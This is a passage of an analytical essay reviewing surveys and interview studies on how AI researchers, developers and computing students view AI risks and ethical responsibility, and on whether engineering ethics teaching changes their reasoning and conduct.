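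The result usually contrasted with UCL's comes from AI Impacts, a research organization that asks AI researchers for forecasts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

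Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He told Scientific American that some required people to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Mitchell pointed out that it recruited from general AI venues and left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk a priority. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are.

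Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, without excluding other concerns. On the charge of bias, she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. For the 2023 survey, her team also invited more people and recruited from six venues instead of two. The paper warns that researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that no one should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

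The critics are right that the percentages are rough. Of the respondents asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general, 47% gave a probability above 10%. Of those asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, 51% did, even though this can't be more likely than the general case. The difference is small enough to be chance, but careful estimates should have been lower for the more specific question.

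Even so, the framing probably didn't create the concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by a different team that didn't ask for probabilities. In that survey, 36% of the computational linguists who responded agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The two surveys are also more compatible than you would expect from the argument between their supporters. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. Many researchers seem to think extinction is possible but worry more about harms that are nearer or more likely. Neither position is disengaged, because a researcher who thinks that talk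 of extinction distracts from discrimination is still thinking about what AI does to people.

Grace and colleagues also showed researchers an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable AI system may do literally what people request instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. That could be a reasonable judgment about timing, or it could be a form of disengagement in which researchers recognize a problem and leave it to someone else.

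The share of surveyed AI researchers who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. These were separate surveys, so the rise may partly reflect changes in who was in the field. Still, the results don't support the idea that AI researchers as a group have been losing interest in the risks. The question was about society's priorities, so the answers don't show whether the researchers planned to do safety research themselves.

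### Newer evidence

AI has advanced a great deal since these surveys. Tech Brew noted in April 2025 that UCL had finished its fieldwork before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were available. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and many of them may think differently now. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

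*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, about 40% of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These figures don't establish a steady rise in concern because the questions are too different. For example, someone who objects to developing AI "as quickly as possible" may be happy with the current speed.

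## How AI developers and computing students explain their choices

Surveys record what AI researchers worry about. The researchers' job applications, projects and papers give a better idea of what they do about those worries, and interviews add their reasons. Those reasons help to show whether someone who works on a harmful product is disengaged, powerless or convinced that it does more good than harm.

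### Where computing students apply for work

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked six considerations and could add a seventh of their own. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, where 1 is the most important. Ethical concerns came last of the six, at 5.01, behind professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Of all respondents, 65% had applied to at least one of five Big Tech companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), as had 70% of the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated.

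Ethics can influence a student's choice of employer even if she ranks it low. Suppose a student would refuse to work for a weapons maker at any salary, and chooses among all other employers by pay. She could truthfully rank pay first and ethics last, because she has already ruled out the employers she objects to. Applying for a job also doesn't commit a student to taking it.

The questions about particular issues are more informative. For each of five issues, students chose one of four statements. Those with a "slight concern" would avoid teams directly involved in the practice, and those with a "concern" would also avoid teams that might be indirectly involved, but both would still apply to other teams at the same company. Only those with a "strong concern" would rule out the company. These are the answers of the final-year students and recent graduates, of whom 73 to 80 answered each question:

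| Issue | No concern | Slight concern | Concern | Strong concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of their work | 47.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17.1% | 36.8% | 30.3% | 15.8% |
| Harm to the environment | 21.3% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 9.3% |
| Invasion of privacy | 21.9% | 35.6% | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| Harm to mental health | 26.0% | 34.3% | 16.4% | 23.3% |

On every issue except military use, about three quarters or more of these students had at least a slight concern. But most of the concerned students would still work elsewhere in the same company, so they seem to treat ethics mainly as a reason to avoid certain teams rather than the employer.

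Military use drew the least concern, and some of those answers reflect sincere disagreement. One student wrote that it would be an honor to serve the country through such work. This student has thought about the social consequences and approves of them, but the questionnaire can record that only as "no concern".

Abdalla and colleagues chose the five issues from earlier research and acknowledge that students may have other ethical priorities. None of the five is about biased decisions, lost jobs or AI systems that people can't control, so a student who worries mostly about those could look apathetic.

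The sample also limits what we can conclude. Abdalla and colleagues recruited volunteers through university departments, professors and Reddit forums. They told students that the survey was about job preferences, which probably reduced the risk that only students interested in ethics would answer. But 129 volunteers can't represent computing students in two countries, and comparisons between smaller groups are even less reliable. For example, 83% of students from Toronto and Waterloo applied to Big Tech, compared with 40% from Queen's University, but only 15 of the final-year students and graduates came from Queen's.

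### The reasons students gave

Students could explain their levels of concern in their own words. The most common type of explanation, given by 18% of respondents, was what Abdalla and colleagues call moral disengagement. One student felt safe because companies collect data on millions of people, and asked, "what's the worst they could do to me?" The researchers count this as minimizing harm.

It may be, but a student who has never thought data collection was wrong isn't morally disengaged in Bandura's sense. The 18% probably includes some students who disagree with the researchers about privacy.

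The students who worried about harm to mental health but said that users "need more self control" are a better example of disengagement, because they said the issue concerned them and then made users responsible for it. Others assigned responsibility to managers or hoped for new laws.

Many students wrote about money. Canadians were more likely to say they were desperate for any job, and one would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Americans more often mentioned pay and career progression. Someone facing homelessness has little power to refuse a job, while someone choosing between two comfortable salaries is deciding how much pay she would give up to act on her objection.

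Abdalla and colleagues also compared students' concerns with their applications. If a student had expressed concern about an issue and applied to a company linked to it, the survey showed her examples of the company's conduct and asked whether they changed her opinion of applying. Only 55% of these students explicitly said the examples made them less likely to apply.

The other 45% aren't necessarily hypocrites. A student with a slight concern about military work might apply to Google's maps team, learn that Google provides cloud services to the US military, and say this doesn't change her mind. Her answer would be consistent, because she had already said that she would work for other teams at such a company. Some students also knew about the conduct before they applied. On mental health, 10 of the 12 who answered knew of at least some of the examples, so they learned little that could change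 their minds. A more telling figure, which Abdalla and colleagues don't report, is how many students said they would never apply to such a company but had already done so.

### What students think other students believe

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view but wrongly assume that most others don't. It is one way silence could keep Cech's culture of disengagement going among students who care.

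Abdalla and colleagues asked students which statement best described them and which best described most job-seeking computing graduates. On military use, 30% of students chose "concern" or "strong concern" for themselves, but only 17% chose one of these for most graduates. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students think their field cares less than it does.

The military figures don't really support this, because nobody was asked to estimate a percentage. "No concern" was by far the most common personal view, at 47.5%, so a student who knew the exact figures for all four views could still choose it as the best description of most graduates. If everyone did so, the 17% would fall to zero even though nobody had underestimated anything.

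The answers on mental health are better evidence. Only 26% of students had no concern themselves, but 43% thought most graduates had none. Those 43% were wrong about the people who took the survey, but they may have been right about graduates in general, since people who volunteer for surveys tend to be more socially engaged. A better test would ask every student in a required course to give their own view and guess how many classmates share it.

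Fear can also keep people quiet even when they know others agree with them. A student who helped Abdalla and colleagues with their research asked not to be named in the paper, in case working on such a political topic hurt the student's career.

### Passing responsibility along the supply chain

Working developers rarely build a whole product, which gives them another reason to think that harm is somebody else's responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Almost all acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone outside their team should deal with it.

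Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Suppose a power plant wants cameras that detect intruders. Academics, who don't need to know about the plant, publish a method for recognizing people in images. An open-source project turns the method into a free model. A contractor then trains the model further for the plant's cameras, without needing to understand the mathematics behind it.

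The interviewees' explanations varied with how close their work was to a finished product. One engineer, whose work was far from any finished product, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer might use the pipe to make gun barrels, but he didn't make the gun. Another engineer, who was closer to the product and built translation demos, knew that translations could be biased. He expected the next engineer to know this too, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. Closer still was a technical lead at a company that makes virtual reality software for defense clients. He was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

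Each of these positions has some merit. The maker of pipe equipment can't follow every pipe, and a client knows more than the translation engineer about where people will use the translations. But dividing responsibility this way works only if everyone in the supply chain passes on warnings with the software. If nobody mentions bias to a client who isn't a specialist, the translation engineer has left them a decision they don't know they have to make. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. With few shared standards and poor records, it is hard to find out who could fix a problem, and everyone can plausibly blame someone else.

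Some of this disengagement comes from how work is assigned. One interviewee said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. He might behave differently if it were part of his job.

The interviews also suggest that these developers still cared about the harms. One found it hard when friends asked whether his work helped drones kill people, because he couldn't deny it. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software ended up. Their disengagement seems to be mostly a failure to accept responsibility at work rather than a lack of concern.

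A client asked for software to track garment workers' movements, and one developer watched the training videos. She saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept delaying the project until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only one who looked at the footage. If so, the division of labor had kept her colleagues from seeing the harm.

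### Blaming the data

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed 57 interviews with AI professionals recruited through LinkedIn events. The interviews were conducted in 2021 and 2023, so they don't cover reactions to the most recent systems. When interviewees discussed who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often blamed the data. One said that a computer is only as biased as what people put into it.

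Blaming the data is partly justified, because a hiring system that learns from a company's past decisions can copy its prejudices. But people chose the data and decided that the finished system was good enough to use, and only people can take responsibility for it or fix it. Another interviewee, himself a developer, made roughly this objection when he told his peers that they couldn't close their eyes and blame bad data.

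Interviewees also consistently said that people outside their organizations should decide trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and fairness. Even a senior AI policy specialist described his role as presenting the options and letting others choose. As with leaving social choices to legislators, this is reasonable only if those others will actually decide.

One interviewee argued that ethics and profit don't conflict, because nobody would buy a model they couldn't trust. He is probably too optimistic, since customers can be happy with a product that harms other people. But if he believes what he said, he is mistaken about markets, and showing him a profitable harmful product would be more useful than urging him to care. Another interviewee acted against his company's interests by blocking a government project to automate university scholarship decisions. So people in the same line of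 work, facing similar incentives, don't all pass responsibility to others.

Other developers may not notice that they are making an ethical choice. Interviews with 40 developers for *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) suggest that they have some authority to intervene, but often don't realize how many ethical decisions they make. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues questioned six people at five companies that developed AI for a much smaller study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). All six said that taking ethics into account was useful, but that their development practices didn't do it.

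That contrast is a little misleading, because the same companies worried about whether people could understand their systems, and three of the five had taken clear steps to make them easier for developers to follow. One respondent avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understood it differently. Some of these developers were probably dealing with ethical problems without calling them that.

### Engineers who objected

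Ruster's literature review *Responsible AI Practices* treats a lack of power to act as a separate barrier from modularity and the belief that technology is neutral. The distinction matters because an engineer can fully accept responsibility and still be overruled.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about times when they had ethical concerns about their work. They recruited people who had such concerns, so the study can't show how common the concerns are among engineers. Participants most often raised concerns about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

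Whether an engineer's objection was addressed depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. One interviewee raised a problem with simulations of construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in well-publicized accidents, so his employer took the problem seriously and traced it to a data entry error. He also worked on software that decided whether homes qualified for flood insurance. The client wanted to round off the homes' GPS coordinates, which could wrongly deny people coverage. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for homes near a boundary so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

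His conscience was presumably much the same in both cases, but accurate crane simulations were good for business, whereas checking borderline homes was extra work for a client who didn't want it. An engineer at a payday lender had even less room to object, because his concern was with the loans themselves, and he thought raising it would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

Engineers said that savings, low debts or parents who could help made it easier to act. Supporting a family made it harder, and so did being on a work visa, because losing the job could mean leaving the country. This fits Layton's view that dependence on an employer keeps engineers quiet. But people remember their own motives selectively, and financial pressure is a more comfortable explanation for not acting than a lack of concern.

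Some engineers resisted without openly objecting, so a researcher who counted only formal complaints would miss them. One deliberately wrote a poor program for getting past spam filters. Another, worried about software that identifies people from their faces, persuaded his managers to build a tool that checks whether two photos show the same person instead, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan.

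A common argument among the students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed was that if they turned down a job, someone else would do it. In one of these cases, an engineer refused a contract and the company hired someone else. He later felt it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. But when another contractor resigned, the client canceled the project. So the argument is sometimes right, but an engineer often can't know in advance whether someone else would do the job if she refused.

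Losing such arguments can have lasting effects. The man who quit over flood insurance became anxious and depressed. Afterwards he tried not to get too involved in new jobs so that he could leave more easily, and a new colleague might think he had never cared.

Many developers comply despite misgivings. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, conducted for researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that surveils citizens.

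IT Brew describes this as turning a blind eye, but some of the 74% may think that surveillance is justified when it prevents attacks, and others may expect to lose their jobs if they refuse. The regret is better evidence that many developers care about the effects of their work. But it doesn't show that they ignored a concern at the time, since the effects may have become clear only after they finished.

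### Disagreement among people with the same cause

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees broadly shared a commitment to ending exploitation but disagreed about what this required. This suggests that profit is not the main cause of disengagement, because if it were, developers working for a good cause should mostly agree on what to do.

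One interviewee designed a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. An abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder or could follow a digital trail to them, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses and includes a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, who searched the dark web for evidence of trafficking, thought that protecting personal data at all costs got in the way, because a digital trail could also lead to a victim's rescue.

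Neither of them is disengaged, and making both care more about victims wouldn't settle the argument. It would help more to find out how often each kind of data leads to a rescue and how often it exposes someone to harm.

Another interviewee, who was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labor at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but the fellowship funding the work didn't provide the money or contacts to do so. The developer eventually lost motivation, so what began as powerlessness may have become disengagement.

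One technology developer in the anti-trafficking field also displaced responsibility, arguing that a creator can never know how people will apply a technology, so whoever applies it must question the ethics. That argument is harder to accept here than in general-purpose research, because anyone who builds an anti-trafficking tool knows roughly what it is for.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked an interviewee involved in investigations whether using demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, and the interviewee didn't know what to add. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that investigative work makes this harm hard to see, which would mean the interviewee failed to recognize it. But the interviewee may instead have recognized the problem and not wanted to discuss it with a researcher.

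### What research papers leave out

Academic researchers may not examine the consequences of their work either, even though they often have more freedom than employees to choose their projects and no client can have them fired for raising a problem. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed computer science researchers for a 2023 paper whose title begins *"That's Important, but..."*. The researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no formal process for doing it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees, who worked at a university, similarly said that conference audiences usually wanted to see results and didn't ask about ethical steps.

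Published papers show what researchers expect to be rewarded for. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues examined highly cited machine learning papers from before 2020 and recorded which values they appealed to. Performance and novelty were among the most common. Few papers connected their project to a social need, and hardly any discussed possible harms. This is weak evidence of what the researchers privately cared about, because a researcher with strong concerns might leave them out if she expects reviewers to find them irrelevant. It is better evidence of the field's norms at the time, which a student reading those papers could easily pick up.

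Papers that do mention society can promise benefits without checking them. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) call statements about a method's social benefits or practical abilities "social claims" and argue that researchers should have to defend them. For example, one paper described its face recognition model as "closely approaching human-level performance". Kou and colleagues contrast such claims with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. They don't show that the paper contributed to the arrest, but they argue that researchers usually support social claims only with scores on standard datasets, which can't show how well a system will work for a police force.

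One objection is that considering social consequences isn't a machine learning scientist's job. Her role is to develop methods that work well on technical measures, and she has no training in social questions. Experienced readers also know not to take the hopeful claims in a paper's introduction too seriously.

If experts ignore these sentences, as the objection says, then the people most likely to believe them are the ones least able to check them, which supports Kou and colleagues' case. Kou and colleagues add that social claims help researchers win funding and influence, and that later papers cite these claims as established. Lack of training is a good reason to leave a claim out, or to work with someone who can test it, but it doesn't justify making the claim anyway.

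Kou and colleagues object to relying on the people who turn research into products to check whether it delivers the promised benefits, because this makes social questions a downstream responsibility by default. The argument for leaving the check to them is the same one Widder and Nafus heard from engineers, and it has the same weakness. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may assume that the researchers tested whether it helps doctors, while the researchers assume that the hospital will.

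Kou and colleagues go too far when they extend the argument to purely theoretical research, which they think can contain implicit social claims. Someone who proves that a training method eventually settles on an answer claims very little about its benefits to society. If she had to defend the proof's social value, she would probably write a vague paragraph that readers would ignore. Requiring a defense is much more reasonable when a paper claims its method will help doctors or the police. Papers at one long-running conference on applications of AI already tend to offer broader evidence for such claims, so the standard can be met.

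## Whether ethics teaching changes engineers

Cech and Finelli want engineering programs to teach much more about duties to the public, and they have some evidence that such teaching works, though "works" can mean several things. A student can enjoy a lecture on privacy and learn nothing from it, or learn to reason well about privacy and still say nothing when her employer misuses customers' data. Students generally like ethics teaching and feel more confident after it, but its effects on moral reasoning are mixed. The main evidence that it changes what engineers do at work comes from a survey that asked them to remember their training.

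### What students think of the lessons

Many computing departments now use embedded ethics modules, short ethics units inside technical courses. Harvard's are among the best known. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes the Harvard pilot, which ran in 14 computer science courses over three semesters. For each course, a philosopher and the professor picked a topic from the syllabus that raised an ethical problem. The philosopher then taught one or two class sessions on it and set an assignment. In the machine learning course, students discussed an employer whose hiring practices made business sense but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. They then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

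In every course, more than 80% of students agreed that the sessions were interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in future computer science courses. But students filled in the survey right after the class, so it couldn't measure whether they kept thinking about the issues.

The ratings still matter, because many students and professors don't want ethics in technical courses at all. When Finelli taught a circuits class about conflict minerals, whose sale finances armed groups, some students objected that the topic didn't belong there, she recalled in the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024). *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, published in The Conversation, reports that about a third of the master's students interviewed seemed apathetic about ethics training, and some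 called ethics classes "just a box to check off". It also cites a 2018 study in which more than a quarter of the engineering professors interviewed saw ethics and societal impacts as outside "real" engineering. Harvard's results suggest that students don't have to react this way.

In two earlier elective courses, the Harvard team also noticed that even students who were sincerely committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it once they had a technical design task. This looks like the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel and Messick described, and it is why the team wanted modules in many courses instead of one separate class. Instructors could therefore use a better test than a satisfaction survey. A few weeks after the module, they could set an ordinary design problem without mentioning ethics and count how many students raise an ethical concern anyway.

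### Knowledge and attitudes

Howland and her colleagues found a small gain in ethics knowledge, but it can't be traced to any particular course. Studies of single modules can isolate the effect of teaching somewhat better, although they mostly measure attitudes rather than knowledge.

In *WIP: An instrument to assess students' perceptions about sociotechnical issues in engineering*, Finelli and Lord (2024) tested a one-hour module on conflict minerals in a large introductory circuits course. The instructor linked the minerals to capacitors, which contain them, set a homework problem, and offered extra credit for researching companies' policies. At the start and end of the course, 170 students rated their agreement with 22 statements on a seven-point scale.

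Students noticed the teaching. Their agreement that the instructor emphasized engineers' social responsibility rose from 4.42 to 5.18, and their agreement that electrical engineering as a discipline emphasized it rose from 4.11 to 4.44. But their own priorities hardly changed. The importance they placed on having a career that helps people went from 5.49 to 5.50, and on integrating social issues into their work as engineering students from 5.35 to 5.36.

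Fewer students put financial security first by the end (5.21 to 4.98), which Finelli and Lord find encouraging. But slightly more put stable employment first (4.50 to 4.71), and slightly more thought community engagement should be separate from engineering work (2.33 to 2.58), though both increases fell just short of statistical significance. With 22 questions, about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the change on financial security may be due to chance.

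These results bear on Cech's view that students lose concern partly because their programs put little emphasis on ethics. By the end of the circuits course, students saw considerably more emphasis on ethics, but their concern had not changed. The module lasted only an hour, and Finelli and Lord say it was unlikely to change much. There was also no comparison class, so the module might have prevented a decline. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that students who notice more emphasis on ethics will come to care more.

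Northeastern University's modules aimed more directly at disengagement. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, wanted to counter four beliefs they had often met in class:

- Technologies are only tools, so any ethical problem belongs to the user.
- Ethical problems can wait for a compliance or oversight board.
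- The law settles what is right.
- Ethical problems have purely technical solutions.

The first two are close to what Widder and Nafus heard from working AI developers.

In fall 2021, the team ran modules in five courses that started with a total of 462 students. Each module took one or two 100-minute class sessions. In the AI course, students first debated whom a self-driving car should hit if it couldn't avoid everyone, then listed the people such cars would affect and how their interests might conflict. In the second session, they looked for sources of bias in real systems, including a tool that screens reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For homework, they analyzed an AI application of their choice.

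Kopec and colleagues registered their study in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. They report that the modules improved the targeted attitudes and made students more motivated to address ethical questions in their field.

It's hard to know how much weight to give the change in attitudes. The instructors argued against four beliefs and the survey then asked about them, so some students may have learned which answers their teachers preferred. The second belief is also partly defensible. If a student thought carefully and agreed with Florman that engineers should leave social choices to public bodies, their answer would look like a failure of the module.

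### Tests of moral reasoning

Tests of moral reasoning are harder to pass by repeating what the teacher said. The one designed for engineers is the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT), which Jason Borenstein and his colleagues adapted from a general test of moral judgment. People read about a dilemma, decide what to do, rate how much various considerations matter and pick the four most important.

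Suppose the dilemma is about the faulty space heater, and its engineer has to decide whether to report that the shut-off sometimes fails. In the test's terms, someone who cares most about whether the engineer will lose her job is using preconventional reasoning. Asking what the company's rules require is conventional reasoning, and asking whether it is fair to expose customers to a risk they don't know about is postconventional. The theory behind the test ranks these from worst to best, so an ethics course succeeds if students' choices shift toward the postconventional considerations.

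In *Assessing the Effects of a Short-Term Global Engineering Ethics Course*, Clancy, Streiner and Zhu report that a semester-long course had raised students' scores and made them care more about fairness and loyalty. In July 2022, they tried a one-week version at Shandong University in China, with three and a half hours of class a day. No score changed significantly, and the postconventional score fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

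They conclude that the short course doesn't seem to bring the same benefits, but the study was too small to tell. It had 38 usable responses from the first day and 19 from the last, with no way to match them by student. With those numbers, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the course raised scores by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is a lot to expect of any ethics class. Students' concern with fairness rose by nearly half a standard deviation, but even that wasn't statistically significant.

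Borenstein and his colleagues had a better comparison when they introduced the ESIT in 2010, because they also tested students who had received no explicit ethics instruction. Students in several of the separate ethics classes improved significantly more than that group, but students in others did not. So a whole course on ethics can improve moral reasoning as the test defines it, but doesn't always.

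The test's ranking is also debatable for engineers. Someone who reports the heater because the profession's code says to put public safety first is reasoning conventionally, but she protects customers just as well as someone who reasons from justice. Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee better conduct. Finelli, Harding and their colleagues followed students who improved on a similar test but cheated more. Students may not even use what they learn. Abdalla and colleagues describe a study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi (2022) in which students in a computing ethics course worked through hypothetical dilemmas, and few referred to the ethical theories they had been taught.

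### What the reviews found

In *A Systematic Literature Review of US Engineering Ethics Interventions*, Hess and Fore (2018) found only 26 journal articles from 2000 to 2015 that described an ethics course or lesson for engineers and how its instructors had evaluated it. Most of the teaching used professional codes, case studies and discussion. Goals and evaluation methods varied so much that Hess and Fore declined to recommend a best approach.

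*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) statistically combined 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in science more broadly and found a modest overall benefit. Courses did better when they used cases and had students practice making decisions. Seminars held separately from the standard curriculum also did better than ethics teaching inside existing courses.

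That last result is awkward for embedded ethics. Grosz and colleagues chose modules because they thought separate courses teach students that ethics is an extra. Cech and Finelli make the same argument about engineering, and cite an earlier study by Finelli and others which found that separate electives influenced engineering students' ethical development less than ethics teaching within engineering courses did.

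Both sides could be right, because they are judging different outcomes. A separate seminar usually has more hours than an embedded module and can attract students who want to be there, so its students should do better on a test at the end of term. Advocates of embedding mostly want to change what students consider part of engineering, which a test of ethical decision-making wouldn't measure. To settle the question, researchers would have to give similar students the same number of hours in each format and compare how they approach technical work a year or two later.

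### Confidence

Students' confidence is one of the easiest things for ethics teaching to raise. Kopec and colleagues report that after Northeastern's modules, students felt better able to handle the ethical questions they expected to meet in their careers. Horton and colleagues (2022) developed a survey that measures computer science students' interest in ethics and technology and how capable they feel of dealing with ethical issues. According to Abdalla and colleagues, first-year students' scores improved when their course included an ethics module. A 2023 follow-up found the same improvement, but several modules in one semester raised students' confidence no more than one did.

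The lack of any extra gain has at least two possible explanations. The first module may teach most of what a short session can teach. Or the survey may mainly measure whether students have recently thought about ethics, in which case a second reminder wouldn't add much. Self-ratings can't rule out the second explanation, which might mean the modules teach less than the ratings suggest.

Students can also feel prepared for ethical problems without being prepared. *Left on their Own* used interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering to examine whether they could handle ethical problems with AI. Some said they knew whom to tell, but when the interviewer asked what they would do if that person brushed them off, most didn't know. One student, who might well have called himself confident on a questionnaire, had a lot of faith in his managers but admitted that he probably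 wasn't equipped to go further if they weren't receptive.

More than half of the students said they felt ill-equipped, and many of these had never considered that such a situation might arise. Most recognized plenty of dangers in AI, from biased training data to military uses, so teaching them what to do when a manager says no would probably help more than teaching them about more dangers.

### A course on how to object

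Cech and Finelli have built a course around that gap. They began with two sessions in a 2021 course for new master's students in electrical engineering, which Davis, Finelli and Cech (2022) describe in *A graduate-level course module to introduce electrical engineering master's students*. One assignment asked students to recall a time when more training would have helped. A student wrote about coworkers who had discussed something unethical at their company: "I just did nothing assuming it would get sorted out." The issue became a huge problem for the company. The student's inaction is an example of diffusion of responsibility.

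*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes the full course, which met for two hours a week over seven weeks in fall 2024. Students first compared the ethics statements of companies such as Google, Amazon Web Services, Lockheed Martin and Palantir with the IEEE code, looking for gaps. Then they studied what stops engineers from acting, including Google's retreat from supporting ethics research. In the last part, on how to intervene, they wrote an op-ed of about 750 words on a problem in their field, learned about legal protections for whistleblowers, and planned in groups how they would report several kinds of wrongdoing.

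Sixteen students took the course and answered the same survey on the first and last days. The clearest change was that they worried more about how advances in technology affect Americans' privacy and security. They also agreed more strongly that they wanted a career that helps people. With so few students, most of the changes could easily be chance. In anonymous comments, every student reported learning something that Cech and Finelli had set out to teach. One wrote, "I am much more aware of my options", and another said they now felt able to bring up social questions in technical discussions without seeming dramatic.

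After the course, students agreed more strongly that their discipline emphasizes engineers' social responsibilities, even though much of the course was about how engineering neglects them. The circuits students' answers shifted in the same direction. Perhaps students answer this survey question by thinking of the class they have just taken. If so, it is a poor measure of what they believe about engineering or what the rest of their program teaches.

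The course was an elective. Cech and Finelli suspect that the students who chose it already cared more than average, so a required course might produce larger changes. That is possible, because people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise. But students who choose a course also tend to be willing to learn from it, and those who see ethics as a formality might change less or come away annoyed.

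Nobody has yet reported whether any of the 16 used what they learned. The course still has a better goal than most because it teaches people what to do after they recognize a problem, but its success depends on what they do the first time a boss ignores them.

### Responses to a falsifying boss

Cech and Finelli first used a hypothetical case to see whether training affects working engineers. Their 2022 paper, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, reported a survey of 120 US engineers recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked the engineers what ethics training they had received in college, then gave them a scenario in which they work at a phone company on a camera that will unlock phones by recognizing faces. In the scenario, they discover that their boss is falsifying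 data to make the division look good, and nobody else knows.

Each engineer saw one of four versions at random, in which the boss falsified data on toxic materials, how well the camera works for dark skin, compliance with disability law, or reports of sexual harassment. They then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how much lower engineers with each kind of training scored than engineers without it, after allowing for education, years since their degree, gender, race, whether they were born abroad, and which version they saw.

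| Statement | Training in ethical responsibilities | Training in responsibilities to public welfare | Training in the societal consequences of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| This issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time in organizations | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| My colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

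(An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.)

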